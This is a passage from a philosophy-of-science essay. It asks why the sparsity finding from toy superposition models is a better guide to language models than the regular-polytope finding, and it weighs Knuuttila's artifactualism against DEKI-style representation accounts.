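
Elhage and colleagues got most of their results the same way, by training small networks, changing a few settings and inspecting the weights. They expected superposition to carry over to language models but were much less sure about the regular shapes, and so far the evidence supports their caution. Building and manipulating models may be how people learn from them, but that doesn't explain why the same manipulations are a better guide to language models for superposition than for the shapes.

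The problem can be stated as an argument about two findings. The sparsity finding is that networks store more features in superposition when features are sparser. The polytope finding is that the arrows representing superposed features form regular polygons and polyhedra.

1. Researchers reached both findings by building, manipulating and inspecting the same kind of small network.
2. They have better reason to extend the sparsity finding to language models than the polytope finding.
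3. Something that both findings share cannot explain a difference between them.
4. So the fact that researchers can build, manipulate and inspect small networks does not explain why the sparsity finding is the better guide to language models.

This selectivity argument has the same form as Sanches de Oliveira's argument against representation. He pointed out that good and bad models both represent their targets, so representation cannot explain why the good ones are good. Anyone who accepts his argument should accept this one too. It also has the same limitation, because manipulating a model may be part of how researchers gain knowledge of a target even if it doesn't guarantee that knowledge.

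An artifactualist could dispute the first step, because the sparsity finding held under more changes of design than the plateau at half a dimension per feature. Scherlis and colleagues' change of task, for example, eliminated the plateau but not the sparsity finding. This difference correctly favors the sparsity finding. But in nearly all these networks, researchers chose the features themselves and made them independent. A finding that holds in ten such designs may still fail in a language model, which differs from all ten in the same ways.

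### Built-in knowledge and triangulation

In her 2011 paper, Knuuttila describes how people learn by manipulating models, but acknowledges that this leaves open what justifies the knowledge they gain. Her answer is distributed justification, the last of her five features of models as tools. Some of the justification comes from knowledge that modelers build into a model, and the rest from comparing the model with other models, experiments, observations and theories.

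She takes the idea of built-in knowledge from Marcel Boumans, who studied how economists construct mathematical models of the business cycle, the alternation of booms and slumps. In *Built-in justification* (1999), he found that the builders of these models tried to meet theoretical, mathematical and statistical requirements and to produce something useful for policy by combining economic theory, policy views, metaphors, mathematical descriptions of the cycle, and data. Because some of these ingredients are facts, a model can have some justification before anyone tests it. Boumans thus rejects the common view that researchers first invent a model and only afterward check it against the facts. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, had written that working only with a model is purely conceptual or mathematical work.

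This kind of justification has a limit. Suppose an economist adjusts a model until its cycles last eight years, because recorded cycles have lasted about that long. The model now contains a fact about real economies, but its eight-year cycles are not a successful prediction, and they provide little support for its other results, such as the effect of a tax cut.

Researchers have to use comparison to establish what they cannot learn from one model alone, which Knuuttila calls triangulation. It works best when the things compared have different weaknesses, as when biologists studied the repressilator with equations, bacteria and electronic circuits. Knuuttila describes the process as complex, indirect and "usually inconclusive". She also holds that if a model represents a real target, this is "always an accomplishment to be independently justified", so researchers cannot cite it at the outset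 as a reason to trust the model.

In her view, even a good fit with data is an accomplishment, because researchers often adjust the model and the data to each other. Liu and colleagues' study of loss and width is a mild example, since they chose what to count as a feature and fitted many separate constants. But they used a single exponent throughout, so the close agreement on that exponent is still evidence.

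### Which assumptions each finding needs

We can test distributed justification on the two findings by asking which assumptions Elhage and colleagues built into their networks and which of these each finding depends on.

| Assumption | Is it true of language models? | Does the sparsity finding need it? | Does the polytope finding need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More features than dimensions | Plausible, but nobody has a full list of features | Yes | Yes |
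| Sparse features | Plausible, but hard to measure without a list | Yes | Yes |
| Each feature has a direction | Good evidence for many features, with possible exceptions such as days of the week | Yes | Yes |
| A nonlinear function at the output | They have nonlinear functions, but often not ReLU | Yes | Yes |
| Independent features | No | Apparently not | Yes, since realistic correlations produced clusters and circles |
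| Features of equal importance and frequency | Almost certainly not | No | Roughly, since a pentagon collapsed when one feature became about 2.5 times rarer |

The sparsity finding depends on assumptions that are probably true of language models, at least approximately. The polytope finding also depends on two assumptions that are false of them, or nearly so. This is a good reason to expect only the sparsity finding to carry over to language models, and a better one than the intuition that Elhage and colleagues said they were relying on in 2022.

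Researchers learn which assumptions a finding depends on largely by changing them and retraining the toy network. They can't learn this way whether a language model meets those conditions. Knuuttila warns that it is often hard to tell which assumptions produce a model's result, but this is easier with toy networks because researchers can retrain them quickly.

However, Knuuttila does not explain how justification passes from an assumption to a particular result. Both findings come from networks that contain the same built-in knowledge. If that knowledge supported every result equally, both findings would share its support, and the selectivity argument would apply to it too. The table avoids this problem by tracing each finding to the assumptions it needs. Knuuttila could adopt this procedure, but her account does not include it.

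Triangulation is of limited help. Other groups have reproduced both the clusters of dimensionalities and the effect of sparsity, so replication doesn't favor one finding over the other. Sparse autoencoders provide evidence about language models, but both they and the small networks are built on the assumption that features are sparse directions. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence than the agreement between equations and bacteria was.

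Researchers can thus use distributed justification to work out where to look for reasons to extend a finding, but not how much weight to give each reason or what to conclude when the reasons conflict.

### What a comparison presupposes

Representationalists can object that triangulation already relies on something like representation. To compare a small network with a language model, researchers have to decide which property of one corresponds to which property of the other.

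In transformers trained on artificial sequences, for example, the corners of the simplexes stand for hidden states, not for features that compete for space. Someone who only counted agreements would still conclude that the polytope finding had passed a test.

Knuuttila's own example, the repressilator, supports the objection. Researchers could not match the quantities in the electronic circuits to those in the bacteria, so in DEKI's terms they had two systems to compare but no key.

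Sartori's *Smugglers of reference* discusses a similar complaint against accounts that explain representation by the inferences people draw. Critics say these accounts smuggle in a more basic relation between model and target, such as similarity or denotation. Artifactualists could likewise be accused of smuggling in a correspondence whenever they mention comparison. Sanches de Oliveira is more vulnerable to this charge because he wants an account with no representational assumptions.

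Knuuttila has a better defense in her 2020 chapter. She accepts that people can translate a model's properties into a target's, but asks where the key for that translation comes from. The word "feature" shows why her question matters, because researchers are still working out what should count as a feature in a language model, partly by training small networks and autoencoders.

She also considers her approach compatible with DEKI except in how the two treat mathematical models, a difference that does not matter for a trained network.

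Sartori describes a key as provisional, something scientists revise as they learn more about the model and the target, so the two positions are close. Researchers can start with a rough correspondence, make a comparison, and use the result to improve the correspondence. The objection shows that triangulation needs keys, but not that the keys must be finished before researchers start.

### Writing out two keys

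Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* applies the idea of a key to neural networks that scientists use as models of the world, such as one that identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels. Shrinking a photograph makes it less like the mole it shows, but the network need not be a worse representation if researchers have a key for translating the result back. Sullivan adds that in some cases the right key may be unknown. Researchers who want to apply results from small networks to language models are in this situation, so it is useful to write out what their keys would have to contain.

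| In the small network | In a language model, for the sparsity finding | In a language model, for the polytope finding |
|---|---|---|
| Input variable | A property of text that one layer encodes as a direction | The same |
| Feature probability p | The share of tokens on which the property is active | The same, but it only has to be low |
| Importance | How much the loss rises, on tokens with the property, when researchers remove its direction | The same, and roughly equal within a group |
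| Hidden dimension m | The number of units in the layer | The same, with a few dimensions reserved for each group |
| Overlap between arrows | Overlap between directions, counted only as more or less | The exact angles between directions |
| Claim about the language model | If the layer's features were rarer, it would store more of them in superposition | The layer's features form small, separate groups with regular shapes |

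The key for the sparsity finding discards most of the numbers. For instance, it turns the threshold of p = 4/7 for two features into the claim that rarity favors sharing. This fits Nguyen's view, as Sullivan summarizes it, that a key for a toy model turns a specific fact into a less specific one. The key for the polytope finding keeps the exact angles, so the language model must match the small network much more closely for the claim to be true.

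Writing out the key also reveals an ambiguity in the statement that sparser features are more often superposed. It could mean that a network has more superposition when all its features are sparser, or that within one network the rarer features are the ones in superposition. Most of the sweeps changed p for every feature at once, so they support the first reading. But when Elhage and colleagues made just one of a network's five features sufficiently rare, the network stopped representing it. A language model might likewise not encode the rarest properties of text.

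### The evidence each key would need

To test the sparsity claim, researchers would need to identify a layer's features using a method that does not assume superposition. They would then measure how often each feature is active and how much its direction overlaps with the others.

Researchers could better test the claim with an experiment, training several copies of a transformer on text in which known properties, such as mentions of particular invented people, occur at different rates. They would keep the architecture and the amount of text the same and compare the overlap between the directions for those properties. If overlap did not increase as the properties became rarer, either the claim would be wrong or the key would need another condition, such as a minimum number of competing features.

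An experiment is necessary because a language model could have both sparse features and superposition without the sparsity causing the superposition. Verreault-Julien (2023) argues in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* that a toy model may accurately represent both a phenomenon and what is supposed to explain it, "yet only possibly explain". A correct key can therefore produce two true statements about a language model without showing how they are connected.

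The polytope claim needs a more complete list of features, because a feature's dimensionality depends on its overlap with every other feature. In a regular pentagon, each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5, or 0.40. Suppose an autoencoder misses one of the five. For a feature whose arrow is 144 degrees from the missing one, the sum of squared dot products falls from 2.5 to about 1.85, and the calculated dimensionality rises to 0.54. The feature then looks more like half of an opposite pair than part of a pentagon. If the autoencoder instead finds all five but represents one twice, the sum for the duplicated feature rises to 3.5 and its dimensionality falls to 0.29.

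Gaps in the list matter less for the sparsity claim, which concerns only whether overlap rises or falls. But the claim depends on rare features, and those would make up most of the gaps, since Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts get their own latents only in larger autoencoders.

Researchers would also have to show that the shapes in a language model have the same cause as those in the small network. One test would be to train wider versions of the same model. If three features form a triangle because the layer has too few dimensions, their arrows should be able to spread out to right angles in a wider layer. If the triangle instead represents three probabilities that add up to 1, it needs only two dimensions however wide the layer is, so it could stay the same.

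Finally, researchers would have to deal with the two assumptions that are false of language models. A new key could translate "regular polygon" as "whatever arrangement has the lowest loss, given how often these features occur together". This claim is more likely to be true, and it fits the clusters and circles that appeared in networks trained on real word counts. But it would be empty unless researchers calculated the expected arrangement before looking at the actual one, since almost any arrangement might have the lowest loss for some pattern of correlations.

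### Correct inside the model and outside it

Sartori distinguishes two ways in which a conclusion drawn from a model can be correct. It is internally correct if people have interpreted the model properly, and externally correct if the target has the properties they ascribe to it. His example is a treasure map. If someone reads every symbol correctly, walks to the right spot and finds nothing there, their conclusion was internally correct but externally wrong.

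Both findings about superposition are internally well supported. An example of an internal mistake would be concluding that every two-feature network without biases stores equally important features as opposites. McGrath's exact solution rules this out, so researchers can discover the mistake without examining a language model.

The two findings differ in external correctness, but both can meet all four of DEKI's conditions. The small networks denote language models and exemplify both the effect of sparsity and the polygons. Researchers can write a key for each finding and impute the result to language models. By the reasoning of the selectivity argument, DEKI's conditions therefore also cannot explain why one finding is the better guide.

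Sartori largely accepts this, since he holds that external correctness always needs some justification from outside the model, and he looks for that justification in much the same places as Knuuttila. Frigg and Nguyen's *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification* (2022) likewise defends their account against the demand that a theory of representation should block unjustified inferences.

DEKI still has an advantage, because its four conditions let researchers state exactly what they are claiming about a language model, and so what would count as evidence. The ambiguity about sparser features is hard to notice until someone writes out the key. The triangles in transformers also stop looking like confirmation once someone specifies what each corner stands for.

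But Sartori's division makes keys look easier to justify than they are. He says the key justifies internal correctness, and that this depends on how the key relates to the assumptions behind the model. Yet Froude's rule for wave resistance is a good key for a model ship because waves around a small hull and a large one obey the same physical law, which is a fact about the ship as well as the model. Similarly, translating "input variable" as "direction in a layer" is appropriate only if language models encode properties as directions. Much of the evidence for a key therefore has to come from the target, and a researcher who knew everything about the small network could still choose the wrong key.

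### Can any general theory do better?

An artifactualist can reply that the selectivity argument asks for an explanation no philosophical theory could provide. In 2011, Knuuttila doubted that any analysis of representation could explain in general why models give knowledge. She thinks the answer has to come from studying particular modeling practices. On this view, the reasons for trusting a result about superposition have to come from interpretability research, just as those for trusting Froude's rule come from fluid mechanics.

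Sartori agrees that there can be no universal answer, because conclusions about a target go beyond the evidence and may always turn out to be wrong. But he complains that describing models as artifacts for answering scientific questions is "terribly general", and says that artifactualists need to provide an alternative explanation of how models succeed.

The reply is right that no formula could determine which results researchers should trust, but some general guidance is still possible. The table of assumptions relied on a procedure that would work for many models, which is to identify the assumptions a result depends on and then check whether the target meets them. In Volterra's equations, the lasting cycles depend on unlimited growth and the effect of fishing does not, so by this procedure the effect of fishing is the better guide to the Adriatic.

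This procedure doesn't settle every case. Sometimes nobody can tell whether the target meets an assumption, and sometimes a result holds in the target for reasons unrelated to the model, as may be true of the 1/m rule for loss. Researchers then have to look for something that the rival explanations predict differently, which takes expertise in neural networks.

### An omission or an error

The selectivity argument does not refute Knuuttila's account, because she requires a separate justification for any link between a model and its target. Her account therefore does not imply that all results of a manipulable model are equally good guides to the target. The history of superposition research also supports her main claim. Researchers learned that training can produce superposition, and that the output ReLU is essential to it in the original network, before anyone could say how the small networks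 related to language models. Her account would be wrong if researchers could learn nothing from such a model until they had shown that it represents its target accurately.

Representationalists can further argue that accuracy in the relevant respects explains why one finding is a better guide to language models than the other, since the two differ in accuracy but not in manipulability. If the sparsity finding holds in language models, part of the reason will be that they, like the small networks, have sparse features and too few dimensions. If the polytope finding fails, part of the reason will be that real features are correlated and unequal.

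Knuuttila would answer that researchers can't use accuracy as evidence, because they are still trying to find out whether the small network is accurate in those respects. She is right about that, but accuracy can explain a success afterward even if researchers couldn't appeal to it beforehand. If a forecaster predicts rain and it rains, the rain explains why the forecast was correct, although the forecaster couldn't have cited it as a reason the day before.

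Her account therefore only partly explains how people gain knowledge of a target from a model. It describes how they build the model and learn from it, and in general terms where their reasons for trusting a result come from, but it doesn't explain why some results are true of the target and others are not. She could fill part of this gap without giving up much, since she already accepts that many models represent their targets successfully. She would have to allow that when researchers learn something about a language model from a small network, the small network's accuracy in certain respects can help explain their success.
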